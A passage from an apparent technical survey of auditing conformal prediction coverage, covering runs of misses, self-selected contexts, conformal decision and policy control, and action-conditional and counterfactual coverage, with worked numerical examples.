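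Two versions of ERT can also rank methods differently. Braun and colleagues compared two standard classification scores on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. L₁-ERT was better for the first score (0.007 against 0.041, where lower is better), but a version based on logarithmic loss was better for the second (0.191 against 0.409). They attribute the difference to the first score producing more empty sets, which always miss. Logarithmic loss penalises such extreme failures heavily, so its ranking is more relevant to an audit of hidden failures. Reporting the share of empty sets, as *Predicted Class Correction* does, would reveal the problem directly.

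In simulations where they could calculate the true coverage, Zhou and colleagues compared their index's ranking of nine methods with the true ranking. With 2,000 cases, half of them used for the audit, agreement ranged from 0.78 to 0.90 across four settings. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and large differences between methods count more. When they restricted the classifier to logistic regression, agreement dropped sharply in a nonlinear setting because a linear boundary couldn't isolate the regions with poor coverage. They recommend auditing at least 400 cases.

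A diagnostic can also mistake noise for uneven coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* proposes measuring the variance of coverage across inputs. If this variance is v, at least a share 1−δ of inputs have coverage of at least

1 − α − √(v(1−δ)/δ).

With a 95% target and a variance in coverage across inputs of v = 0.01, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 65% or more. The marginal guarantee alone ensures only 50% coverage for that share of inputs. To estimate v, the paper averages Z over each input's nearest neighbours, using five neighbours for about 250 cases. Even if coverage were exactly 95% everywhere, these averages would have a variance of 0.95 × 0.05/5, or 0.0095. The paper's estimates on crime data with about 250 cases were between 0.007 and 0.010, so they may be entirely noise.

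### Misses over time

In a sequence, rolling coverage shows whether a group's misses are bunched in time. After each of the group's rounds, it is

(hits in the group's last w rounds) / w.

The window should count only the group's own rounds. If a group appears once in every ten rounds, the last 100 rounds of the whole sequence contain only ten of its cases. A smaller w makes the window react faster but also makes it noisier. A long sequence contains many windows, so some will show low coverage by chance.

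The longest run of consecutive misses needs no window. Suppose a group misses ten times in a row in every hundred rounds and never otherwise. Its average coverage is 90%, but the run of ten exposes the failure. If misses were independent with probability α, the chance of at least one run of r or more misses in n rounds would be approximately

1 − exp(−n(1−α)α^r).

If misses are independent, the chance of at least one run of three consecutive misses in 1,000 rounds at a 90% target is 59%. The chance is 9% for a run of four and 0.9% for a run of five, so a run of five in one group is strong evidence that misses are bunched. But if an auditor checks 50 separate groups of 1,000 rounds each, the chance that at least one has such a run is about 36%. A long run is even more surprising for methods like ACI, which widen their sets after a miss.

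Looking for long runs of misses is a poor way to detect a steady shortfall in coverage. If a group has 80% coverage and its misses are independent, the chance of seeing five consecutive misses in 1,000 rounds is only about 23%, although the group's average coverage over those rounds would make the shortfall obvious.

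## What happens when the system's own decisions determine which cases it meets?

An audit takes the mix of cases as given, but a delivery robot chooses its own streets. After several misses in a crowded market, its planning rule may keep it away for weeks, so its decisions determine which predictions it makes next. The online guarantees still hold because they apply to any sequence of cases, including one the system produces itself, but that sequence may contain very few hard cases.

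### A long-run bound on decisions

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, extend ACI from prediction sets to decisions. Their controller adjusts a number λ that sets how aggressively the system acts, such as the speed of a conveyor belt. Each round produces a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1, and the user picks a target ε for the average loss. The update is

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t).

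A loss above the target makes the next decision more cautious, and a loss below it makes the next decision more aggressive.

ACI's proof relies on the full prediction set, which can't miss. For decisions, Lekeufack and colleagues assume instead that there is a safe level λ_safe. If λ stays at or below this level for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds must be at most ε. They allow K rounds because a robot may need time to brake. Adding up the updates then gives, after t ≥ K rounds,

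average loss ≤ ε + [(λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K] / t.

If λ starts one unit above the safe level, η is 0.05 and K is 5, the average loss after 1,000 rounds is at most 2.5 percentage points above the target.

The safe level has to work in every situation the controller can reach. A car at full speed a few metres from a wall has no safe action left, so the assumption fails there.

Even when the assumption holds, the bound applies only to the average over the rounds that took place. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy area, using recorded video for the pedestrians' movements. The target was an average distance of at least two metres to the nearest person. With the smallest step size, the robot averaged 3.3 metres but still collided with someone. A planner that ignored people averaged 4.1 metres and also collided, because it was far from people for most of its route. With larger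 step sizes, the controller avoided collisions in this one scene. The average distance was above two metres in all these runs, so meeting the target didn't show whether a run was free of collisions.

The theorem also puts no upper limit on λ. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each loss-free round raises λ by 0.005, so 1,000 easy rounds raise it by 5. If a hard situation follows, the system is at its most aggressive when it meets that situation, and undoing the increase takes 53 rounds of maximum loss. The user can prevent this by capping λ, without weakening the bound.

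### Meeting the target with easy rounds

Suppose a system misses 2% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, and the target miss rate is 10%. It can meet the target in two ways without improving on hard cases.

| | Easy rounds | Hard rounds | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 700 | 300 | 134 | 13.4% |
| After replacing 100 hard rounds with easy ones | 800 | 200 | 96 | 9.6% |
| After adding 500 easy rounds | 1,200 | 300 | 144 | 9.6% |

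Replacing hard rounds prevents 38 misses. Adding easy rounds lowers the average miss rate, but the system makes ten more misses than before. Both changes produce the same miss rate, so an auditor also needs the number of misses and the number of hard rounds.

Fewer misses don't prove that avoidance was sensible, because the loss may not measure the harm avoidance does to people. A robot that detours around a crowd loses a minute. An ambulance service that stops answering calls from a difficult district may improve its record, but patients there get no help. Avoidance is sensible if leaving the hard cases unserved does little harm, or if someone else can handle them better.

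Dilution can also occur when a system counts every round equally. In another of Lekeufack and colleagues' simulations, a robot picks items from a conveyor belt, and the target is at most 5% failed grasps. The failure rate is proportional to the belt's speed and reaches 20% at full speed, so a steady quarter speed meets the target. Alternating between half speed and a near standstill would also give an average of 5% per round, but nearly all the items would arrive in the fast rounds, where 10% of grasps fail. The controller did well in the simulation and didn't show this problem, but its guarantee doesn't rule it out. Weighting each round by its number of items would rule it out.

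### How a hard context runs out of data

A system that avoids a hard context also stops learning about it. Suppose the robot enters the market only if every outcome in its prediction set is acceptable. Misses there widen the sets until the rule keeps the robot out. Narrower sets would let it back in, but while it stays away, it can't collect the outcomes it needs to check whether narrower sets would be enough.

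Suppose the robot enters the market 50 times in 100,000 rounds and misses every time. Those misses add 0.05 percentage points to its average miss rate. If the overall rate is exactly 10%, the rate everywhere else is 9.955%, so the average does not reveal the failure.

This can happen even with a group method. Suppose GCACI has one group for all rounds and one for the market, with a step size of 0.01 and a 90% target. The parameter for all rounds stays near 0.5, and scores in the market are always 1. Each miss raises the market's parameter by 0.009, so on the 50th visit the threshold is only about 0.94. The sets would start to cover at around the 57th visit, but the robot stops going before then.

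The group guarantee still holds here. Its error bound shrinks as the group's own rounds accumulate, but the market stays at 50 rounds however long the robot runs. GCACI's bound for 50 rounds is far above 100 percentage points, so it rules out no level of coverage. POGO's bound, which is tighter for rare groups, is about 63 points. That would rule out 50 straight misses but still allow coverage as low as 27%.

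The sets for the market can also change without new evidence from the market, because the threshold there includes the parameter for all rounds, which keeps changing with cases elsewhere. If those cases become easier, the market's sets shrink too and may be too small when the robot returns.

Researchers who study learning call a related bias the Hot Stove Effect. A learner that avoids options it believes are bad never finds out when it has underestimated one, but it corrects overestimates because it keeps choosing those options. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if the learner still chooses the apparently worse option, but less often. For example, suppose a route is neither better nor worse than the alternative, but the first trip looks one unit better or worse by chance. After a good first trip the learner takes nine more,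 and after a bad one only one more. If the later trips average zero, its final estimates are +0.1 and −0.5, which average −0.2.

Too much caution can stop a system from doing its job. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes an agent in a grid world whose goal lies outside the area it has mapped. If the penalty for uncertainty is slightly too high, the agent keeps replanning inside the mapped area and never leaves it.

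### Three readings of the same target

A 90% coverage target can mean three different things when the system influences which cases it meets.

| Reading | What must be at least 90% | In the market example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual visits | Coverage over the rounds that took place | 90% |
| Fixed reference mix | Coverage in each context, weighted by shares chosen in advance | 85.5%, if the market has a weight of 5% |
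| Every episode | The probability of coverage in each episode | 0% for an episode in the market |

ACI and conformal decision theory control coverage or loss over the contexts the system actually visits, so a change in the mix of those contexts can improve the result. The group methods also count actual visits, but separately for each group.

If the coverage rate is weighted by a fixed reference mix of contexts, the system can't raise it by going elsewhere. The weights could come from the cases that arrived before deployment, or from the cases that people want the system to handle. But the calculation needs a coverage rate for every context with a positive weight. The only evidence from the market is 50 old visits, so the reference rate stays uncertain without more data.

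Applying the target to each episode prevents good episodes from offsetting bad ones, but it still permits one episode in ten to fail. If the probability is also averaged over starting conditions, episodes with a rare and dangerous start can fail every time.

### Reweighting old data for a new policy

A developer often has an old policy with an acceptable level of risk and a new one that should perform better. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from the old policy to decide how far to move towards the new one. In context x, their combined policy chooses action a with probability proportional to

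min(π_new(a|x), β·π_safe(a|x)).

A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the new one.

Suppose the safe policy takes a shortcut through the market on 1% of trips and the new policy takes it on 50%. With β = 5, the combined policy takes it on 9.1%. To estimate the combined policy's risk, the method weights each past trip by the combined policy's probability of choosing that route divided by the safe policy's, which gives 9.1 for shortcuts and 0.92 for other trips. If 40% of shortcuts and 5% of other trips fail, the estimated risk is 8.2%, compared with 22.5% for the new policy on its own.

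The method tries values of β from the most cautious upwards and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the target. The estimate includes an imaginary next case with the worst possible loss. If losses lie between 0 and B, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·s,

where α is now the target risk and s measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one past case is replaced by another. The result requires a safe policy, known action probabilities and exact weights. Computing exact weights over many rounds is impractical, so the experiments used approximations.

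In tests on three regression datasets, a program chose which examples to learn from under a constraint. It kept the violation rate at the 20% target while its prediction error fell. In a simulated search for useful biological sequences, over 80% of the program's proposals were soon infeasible without a limit on the infeasible share. Moderate limits slightly improved the best result, probably because the program wasted fewer trials.

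Reweighting corrects for a change in how often the system takes an action, as long as the old data contain enough examples of it. If 1,000 old trips include only ten shortcuts, the estimate for the market depends on those ten. If the safe policy never takes the shortcut, the combined policy never does either, and there is still no data from the market. The guarantee also averages over contexts and assumes that their distribution is stable. Choosing a route can count as an action, but the weights don't account for any effect today's route has on who is in the street tomorrow.

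An expected loss that meets its target can also hide high risk from an unlucky draw of the calibration data. If the chosen policy has a 5% risk for nine draws out of ten and 55% for the tenth, the expected risk is 10%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a margin for the largest underestimate of risk across all the candidate policies. In the limit of many rounds, the probability of choosing a policy whose risk is too high is then at most a level the user sets. The theorem assumes that contexts are drawn independently from a fixed population and that every action has a positive probability, so it doesn't apply to a system that has completely stopped entering a context.

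### Bounding the effect of a policy change

Sometimes other people react to the new policy. A self-driving car might predict a pedestrian's path and stay outside a tube around that path, with a radius based on past prediction errors. If the car changes its plan, the pedestrian may walk differently, and then the old errors no longer show how wide the tube should be.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate after every change of controller. They prove that the process settles if changing the safety distance by one metre changes the next calibrated distance by less than one metre. But the coverage guarantee applies only once the process has settled, and early versions of the controller are on the road before then.

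Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give a guarantee for each update. They add a margin to the radius q calibrated under the current plan:

new radius = q + L·(size of the change in plan),

where L is a bound on how strongly the pedestrian's path can respond. The new plan itself depends on the new radius, so the method has to find both together. If the plan changes smoothly with the radius, let κ be the most that a one-metre change in radius can move the pedestrian. When the radius can shrink, the formula becomes

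new radius = (q + κ·old radius) / (1 + κ).

With an old radius of 2 metres, q = 1 metre and κ = 0.25, the new radius is 1.2 metres. This 0.8-metre reduction can move the pedestrian by at most 0.2 metres, so the formula adds 0.2 metres to q.

The researchers set the target to 90% in their experiments and allowed a 5% chance of unlucky calibration data. With probability at least 95%, the next plan has at least a 90% chance of staying safe for the whole episode. This guarantee requires a safe initial radius, a feasible plan and a valid L. The validity of L is the hardest to check, because L depends on the unknown behaviour of other people, and an estimate from data can be too low.

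In a car–pedestrian simulation with 1,000 runs per episode, coverage stayed on target while the radius shrank. Recalibrating without the margin made coverage fall almost to zero in the early episodes before it recovered. In a second simulation, with drones, no method caused a collision with or without the margin. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions and reacted little to the policy changes, so this test is no evidence that the margin was necessary.

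A calibrated margin can make a safe system unsafe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system must keep its state at or above zero, but its model has the direction of the controls wrong. The policy that collects the calibration data happens to push the state upwards, so it is always safe. The new controller uses the calibrated margin to push harder in the direction that is safe according to the model, and this drives the state below zero.

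*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the approach to teams of robots. After each update, its guarantee holds separately for each class of robot, such as ground or aerial, so good predictions for one class can't offset bad ones for another. The guarantee doesn't separate easy missions from hard ones within a class.

### Forced visits and their cost

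The most direct way to end data starvation is to reserve some rounds for the avoided context. If the robot enters the market on one round in a hundred, it makes 1,000 visits in 100,000 rounds, and POGO's bound falls from 63 points to 7.6. The visits should happen at random times, because a robot that goes only on quiet mornings will collect little information about busy afternoons.

A 90% target implies about 100 misses in the market over 1,000 visits, and POGO's bound allows up to 176. That many misses may be acceptable in exchange for the information if a miss means a late parcel, but not if it means hitting someone.

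A safer option is for the operator to use a camera at the edge of the market to record where people walk, then compare their paths with the prediction sets without sending the robot in. But people may walk differently around a robot, in which case the recordings don't show how well the sets would cover their paths during a real visit.

For irreparable errors, even a very low average miss rate can be too high. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in round t is 1/t, starting from the second round. The average chance per round tends to zero, and over the first 1,000 rounds it is about 0.65%. But the chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe is

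(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)···(1 − 1/1,000) = 1/1,000.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. They note that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees rely on trying every kind of behaviour, which is unacceptable if some mistakes are irreparable. Their system can instead ask a mentor for help. They prove that, in general, any algorithm must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that a standard online algorithm could learn, the system can eventually do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

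*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simple rule of this kind. The system acts on its own if its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. For the robot, a human operator could take over at the entrance to the market. This avoids a dangerous trial, but the operator supplies only a safe way to act. Someone still needs to record what happened so that the system can check whether its prediction sets cover the true outcomes there.

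## Should coverage hold for each action the system takes?

A system's decisions divide its cases into groups. A hospital that uses prediction sets to choose treatments operates on some patients and tells others to wait. The overall coverage rate includes all these patients, and those who have operations may be too few to affect it much.

### From a prediction set to an action

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, asked how a cautious decision-maker should use a prediction set. Each combination of an action a and a true label y has a utility u(a, y). For each input x, the decision-maker picks an action a(x) and a certificate ν(x), which is a level of utility that the outcome should reach. The policy is safe if

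P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

and the best safe policy is the one with the highest average certificate.

The max-min rule finds each action's lowest utility over the labels in the prediction set, then chooses the action whose lowest utility is highest. That utility is the certificate. Whenever the set contains the true label, the outcome is at least as good as the certificate, so if the sets have 90% coverage, this guarantee holds at least 90% of the time.

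The next table gives utilities for four actions after a chest X-ray.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains only COVID-19, the rule chooses quarantine, with a certificate of 10. If it also contains pneumonia, the four worst cases are 0, 3, 3 and 7, so the rule orders more tests.

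Kiyani and colleagues prove that for α below one half, no rule does better in the worst case than the max-min rule if the decision-maker knows only the sets and their marginal guarantee. Even someone who knew the whole population could do no better than the max-min rule with well-designed sets. Such sets can be built from the best safe policy by having each set contain the labels for which the policy's action reaches its certificate. These sets cover exactly when the outcome reaches the certificate, and the max-min rule applied to them gives certificates at least as high.

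The rule ignores how bad things can get outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that a rare disaster can dominate the average loss. For a decision-maker who wants a low expected loss, they score each action by

worst loss inside the set + α · (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

leaving out the second term if it is negative. Suppose α is 0.05, and an operation has a worst loss of 2 inside the set and 100 outside it, while waiting has a worst loss of 5 either way. The max-min rule operates, but the corrected scores are 6.9 for operating and 5 for waiting. The derivation assumes coverage at every input, which no useful distribution-free method can guarantee, so with ordinary conformal sets the correction has only experimental support.

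### When safe defaults hide a risky action

The safety condition is an average over all actions. In this invented example, a hospital treats 1,000 patients with a 90% target.

| Action | Patients | Outcomes that reach the certificate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 950 | 880 | 92.6% |
| Operate | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The hospital meets its target even though most operations turn out worse than promised. It could still meet the target if all of them did, because operations make up less than a tenth of the cases, and the same is true of any group that small.

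In drug discovery, a laboratory might pursue a compound only if its prediction set contains "active" and nothing else. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of real data in which more than 30% of such sets were wrong, even though the allowed miss rate was 1%.

### Coverage within each action

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the target within each action. If a_C(x) is the action that the max-min rule chooses from the set C(x), action-conditional coverage means

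P(Y ∈ C(X) | a_C(X) = a) ≥ 1 − α for every action a.

With the chest X-ray utilities, the rule selects quarantine only when the prediction set contains only COVID-19. A 95% coverage target for quarantine therefore requires that at least 95% of the patients assigned to it have COVID-19.

The actions divide the cases into groups, but these groups depend on the sets that the method is still calibrating. Suppose the sets for 100 patients lead to operations, and 80 of those sets cover. If the group did not depend on the sets, enlarging them could not lower that number. But suppose adding a second label to the sets of 40 patients changes their decision from operating to waiting. If 36 of those 40 sets already covered, then 44 of the remaining 60 do, so coverage among operations falls from 80% to 73%.

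Zhu and colleagues prove that sets with action-conditional coverage always give a policy that is safe within each action, by applying the earlier proof to one action at a time. The converse fails, so the best such policy may not correspond to any choice of sets. Suppose an operation is worth 10 for appendicitis and 0 otherwise, while a scan is worth 9 for appendicitis and 8 otherwise. A policy free to pick any action could scan a patient who certainly has appendicitis, with a certificate of 9, to raise the share of scans whose certificates hold. No prediction set leads to a scan with that certificate. A set with only appendicitis leads to an operation, and a set with both labels leads to a scan with a certificate of only 8. In the marginal problem, switching this patient from a scan to an operation does no harm because all cases count towards the same average.

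The hospital can avoid the circularity more simply by using separate data to fix its policy before calibration. The actions then define ordinary groups that don't overlap, and the hospital can calibrate a certificate for each one separately. But it can't use the calibration results to adjust the policy. If the certificate for operations turns out to be very low, the policy still selects the same patients for operations, and changing it would require a new calibration.

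### One price per action

The method of Zhu and colleagues, AC-RAC (Action-Conditional Risk Averse Calibration), adjusts the sets and actions together. For a given input, a larger set has a higher chance t of containing the true label but usually a lower certificate. AC-RAC gives each action a price λ_a and picks the option with the highest value of

certificate + λ_a · (t − (1 − α)).

A weight sets the reward for coverage above the target and the penalty for coverage below it. RAC, an earlier method by Kiyani and colleagues, uses the same weight for all actions.

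Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% chance of COVID-19, 6% of pneumonia, 3% of lung opacity and 1% of being normal. The target is 95%, and the price for more tests is 20.

| Set | Action | t | Certificate | Value if quarantine's price is 20 | Value if it is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Quarantine | 0.90 | 10 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| COVID-19, lung opacity | More tests | 0.93 | 8 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
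| All except normal | More tests | 0.99 | 7 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| All four | More tests | 1.00 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

At a penalty of 20, the system quarantines the patient. If quarantine decisions have been wrong too often, calibration raises the penalty, and at 50 the system orders more tests instead.

To find the prices, AC-RAC adapts the conditional calibration method of Gibbs and colleagues, which includes the new case in the fit:

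1. Give the new case a candidate label and add it to the calibration data.
2. Use the current prices to work out every case's set and action.
3. Raise the price of each action with coverage below the target, and lower it for each action with coverage above. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prices settle.
4. Keep the candidate label if the new case's set contains it.

The theorem gives actions the same bounds that conditional calibration gives groups. Coverage within action a is at least 1 − α. If the draws are independent and the scores are continuous, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most K / ((n + 1) · P(action a)), where K is the number of actions and n is the number of calibration cases.

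The proof has two gaps. First, it assumes the loss has zero slope at its minimum. That holds for fixed groups, but here a small change in price can switch a case to another action, which can make the loss jump, and a minimum at a jump need not have zero slope. Second, the proof uses the action given by the true label's prices, but the system acts on a final set that combines results from different candidate labels. With thousands of calibration cases, one candidate label barely changes the prices, so the two actions should usually match. Even so, checking coverage for each action on fresh data is safer than relying on the stated bound.

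### Chest X-rays and film ratings

Zhu and colleagues tested AC-RAC on a public collection of chest X-rays, with a target of 95% and the ChatGPT-generated utilities in the first table. They compared it with RAC and with two standard conformal scores followed by the max-min rule. A fifth method calibrated the model's probabilities and chose the action with the highest expected utility. The next table shows how often each method took each action.

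| Method | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-RAC | 4.9% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 91.3% |
| RAC | 30.9% | 0.7% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Score from the label's probability | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0% | 95.1% |
| Score from cumulative probability | 12.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 87.0% |
| Highest expected utility | 44.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 53.7% |

In the reported experiments, only AC-RAC had valid coverage for every action. It made critical errors, meaning choices with very bad outcomes, in 0.35% of cases, compared with 3.99% for RAC. But its average worst-case utility was slightly lower than RAC's.

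Much of this safety comes from ordering more tests, which AC-RAC did for 91% of patients and RAC for 68%. Zhu and colleagues argue that AC-RAC is not overly cautious because its sets average 3.37 labels, only 3.7% more than RAC's 3.25. But RAC's average of 3.25 is inconsistent with its action frequencies. With these utilities, the max-min rule orders more tests for every set with two or more labels, so the 32% of RAC's patients who didn't get them had at most one label each. Even if the other 68% had all four labels, the average could not exceed 3.05. RAC's average set size and action frequencies may come from different runs, and the action frequencies better show how much caution AC-RAC adds.

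Another test reduced one action's share of the calibration data from 5.3% to 0.1%. AC-RAC's coverage for that action stayed between 92.7% and 93.4%, well above RAC's 87.1% but below the 95% target. With only about 2,100 calibration images, a 0.1% share is about two images, far too few to learn a threshold from. The stability therefore probably comes more from the prediction model than from the calibration.

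The other experiment used film ratings from one to five, and the system had to decide whether to recommend each film. Recommending a film had a utility equal to its rating minus three, and not recommending it had a utility of zero. AC-RAC was again the only method to keep misses within the 5% limit for both actions, and its average utility was within 5% of RAC's. The constraint matters mainly for recommendations, because a system that doesn't recommend a film can return all five ratings without losing any utility.

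### Agents who maximise expected utility

The max-min rule is for people who want to avoid bad outcomes. Someone who wants the best average outcome needs accurate probabilities instead of sets. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call forecasts decision calibrated if the average loss a decision-maker would calculate from them equals the actual average loss. This must hold for every loss function in a chosen class and every decision rule that is optimal for some loss function in that class.

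Decision calibration is a condition on averages within each action. If patients whose forecasts make surgery the best choice have an average forecast probability of appendicitis of 80%, then 80% of them must have it. Full calibration would require accuracy for every distinct forecast, and seven conditions with probabilities in steps of 10% allow 8,008 distinct forecasts. Decision calibration for K actions needs only K averages for each decision rule, and Zhao and colleagues prove that the amount of data required grows polynomially with the numbers of actions and labels. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the decision rule with the largest errors and shifts the forecasts within each action to correct them.

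Zhao and colleagues tested decision calibration on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, with three actions and 500 random loss functions. About five rounds of correction substantially reduced the gap between predicted and actual losses, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. On ImageNet, the benefit was smaller with 1,000 classes than with ten. Finding the worst decision rule exactly is also hard, so they use a smooth approximation. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions.

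*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that if forecasts are decision calibrated, a decision-maker who wants the best worst-case expected utility can act as if the forecasts were correct. This guarantee doesn't make each action safe in the sense of Zhu and colleagues. Suppose an operation is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the forecasts correctly give an 80% chance of success. The predicted average of 8 is accurate, but one operation in five fails.

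Noarov and colleagues extend this kind of calibration to adversarial sequences. Their forecasts stay unbiased on a list of events, which can include "the best action is to operate" or "the best action is to operate and the patient is over 60". The algorithm can serve many decision-makers with different utilities at once, and each of them has low swap regret, defined here over actions instead of thresholds.

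The same algorithm can provide action-conditional coverage if its list of events includes, for each pair of action and label, the event that the system takes that action and its set contains that label. Among the rounds with a given action, the average forecast probability of the labels in the sets then approaches the share of sets that cover. If every set has a forecast probability of at least 90%, coverage within each frequent action is at least 90%, apart from a shrinking error. The guarantee is again weak for rare actions. With four actions, four labels and 10,000 rounds, the error bound for an event that occurs 100 times is about 1.3, ignoring constants, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. The algorithm also requires the true label on every round.

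### Coverage for selected cases

Sometimes the decision comes before the prediction set. A laboratory might pick the ten most promising compounds and only then ask how uncertain their predictions are. Jin and Ren call the appropriate target selection-conditional coverage:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | the case was selected) ≥ 1 − α.

An older measure, the false coverage rate, is the expected share of selected cases whose prediction sets miss the true outcome, counted as zero when the system selects nothing. It is weaker when few cases are available. For a single new patient, it is the probability that the hospital operates and the set misses, so if 5% of patients have operations and all of their sets miss, the rate is only 5%.

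Jin and Ren's method, JOMI, swaps the new case with each calibration case in turn and checks whether the selection rule would pick the calibration case in the new case's place. It calibrates only on the cases that pass. Given the selection, these are exchangeable with the new case, so the usual ranking argument applies. This works for any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration data, including rules based on preliminary prediction sets. But the final set may no longer support the decision. A laboratory might select a compound because its preliminary set contained only "active", then find that the recalibrated set also includes "inactive".

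When cases arrive one at a time, earlier selections can change the rule for selecting later ones. Suppose a clinic scans patients whose risk score is above a cut-off, and raises the cut-off after each scan. A new patient's cut-off then depends on earlier patients, so swapping the new patient with an earlier one could change the later decisions. Sale and Ramdas (2025), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, show that an earlier method, CAP, lacks the selection-conditional coverage claimed for it because it doesn't fully account for the effect of such swaps.

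A method called EXPRESS keeps a past case only if the current rule would select it and every earlier rule would have treated it the same way as the new case. Swapping the two cases then changes no decision, but few past cases may remain. In a simulation with 30 cases and an allowed miss rate of 40%, EXPRESS had exact coverage, but about 18% of its intervals were infinite. Comparing only the most recent rules, or combining the result with a separate offline sample, reduced this problem.

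*Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) uses permutation tests for selection rules that depend on the order of past cases. The method in *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) updates its threshold only on selected rounds, much as ACI does on all rounds, and keeps the miss rate on those rounds close to the target. Both guarantees apply only to selected cases. If a hospital selects patients for surgery, they don't apply to the patients it sends home, whereas action-conditional coverage applies to both groups.

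### Rare actions and long lists of actions

A system can meet an action-conditional target by never taking a risky action, because there are then no cases on which to measure that action's coverage. For example, a hospital that never operates would meet the target for surgery, even if many patients needed it. In the chest X-ray experiment, four of the five methods never chose quarantine, so they had no coverage rate for it.

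AC-RAC aims for the highest average certificate, which discourages the system from avoiding an action only if that action is much better than the alternatives. In the utility table, quarantine is worth 10 for a patient with COVID-19 and more tests are worth 8, so giving up quarantine would reduce utility by at most two units per such patient. An auditor should report how often the system takes each action, and how often patients with each true condition receive the right one. The auditor could use the second figure to detect whether a hospital was withholding operations from people who needed them.

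As with any other group, coverage can hold on average for a frequent action but fail for a small subset of its cases, such as emergency operations. Protecting that subset requires treating it as a separate group and having enough cases in it.

A tight upper bound on coverage requires much more data when there are many actions. If a system takes K actions equally often, the upper bound for AC-RAC exceeds the target by K²/(n + 1). With 100 actions, keeping this excess to one percentage point requires about a million calibration cases. Zhu and colleagues tested versions of the X-ray task with up to ten actions. The critical error rate stayed at or below 0.35%, but with eight actions overall coverage rose to 98%, above the 95% target.

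For a continuous choice such as a drug dose, they suggest dividing the range into a finite list of doses, which keeps the theorem's guarantee for that list. They also suggest letting the price vary smoothly with the dose so that similar doses can share data, but this would need a new proof. Noarov and colleagues can handle some very large sets of actions, such as all routes through a road network. Because a route's cost is the sum of its roads' costs, they forecast the cost of each road instead of each route. This gives low regret for average costs, including on chosen subsets such as rainy days when the route uses a toll road, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for each route.

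All these methods assume that the system's action does not affect the label. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, but a patient's recovery depends on the treatment, so *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) gives each action its own outcome.

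## Does coverage on the chosen actions say anything about the actions not chosen?

A hospital that operates on a patient never learns how that patient would have done without surgery. Its records show how often its prediction sets covered the outcomes of the treatments it gave. To choose between treatments, it also needs reliable sets for the treatments it didn't give, and good coverage on the ones it gave doesn't ensure that.

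### Potential outcomes

Statisticians give each patient a potential outcome Y(a) for every action a, such as the number of days to recovery after waiting and after an operation. The hospital takes one action and sees only that action's outcome. *Conformal Inference of Individual Treatment Effects Using Conditional Density Estimates* (2025) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and sets out the usual assumptions for dealing with it:

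- The recorded outcome is the potential outcome of the action taken, and one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient.
- The records include every factor that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. A missing factor of this kind is an unrecorded confounder.
- Every action has some chance of selection in every context.

The chance of selecting an action in a given context is its propensity.

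Marginal and action-conditional coverage count only the outcomes of actions the system took. Counterfactual coverage of action a is the share of all rounds in which the set for a contains Y(a), including the rounds in which the system took a different action.

In this invented example, a hospital has 400 mild and 400 severe cases. It chooses at random whether to operate or wait, and operates on one quarter of the mild cases and three quarters of the severe ones. The table shows how many prediction sets cover the outcome.

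| Action | Mild cases | Severe cases | Action-conditional coverage | Counterfactual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 300 of 300 (100%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 360 of 400 (90%) | 80% |
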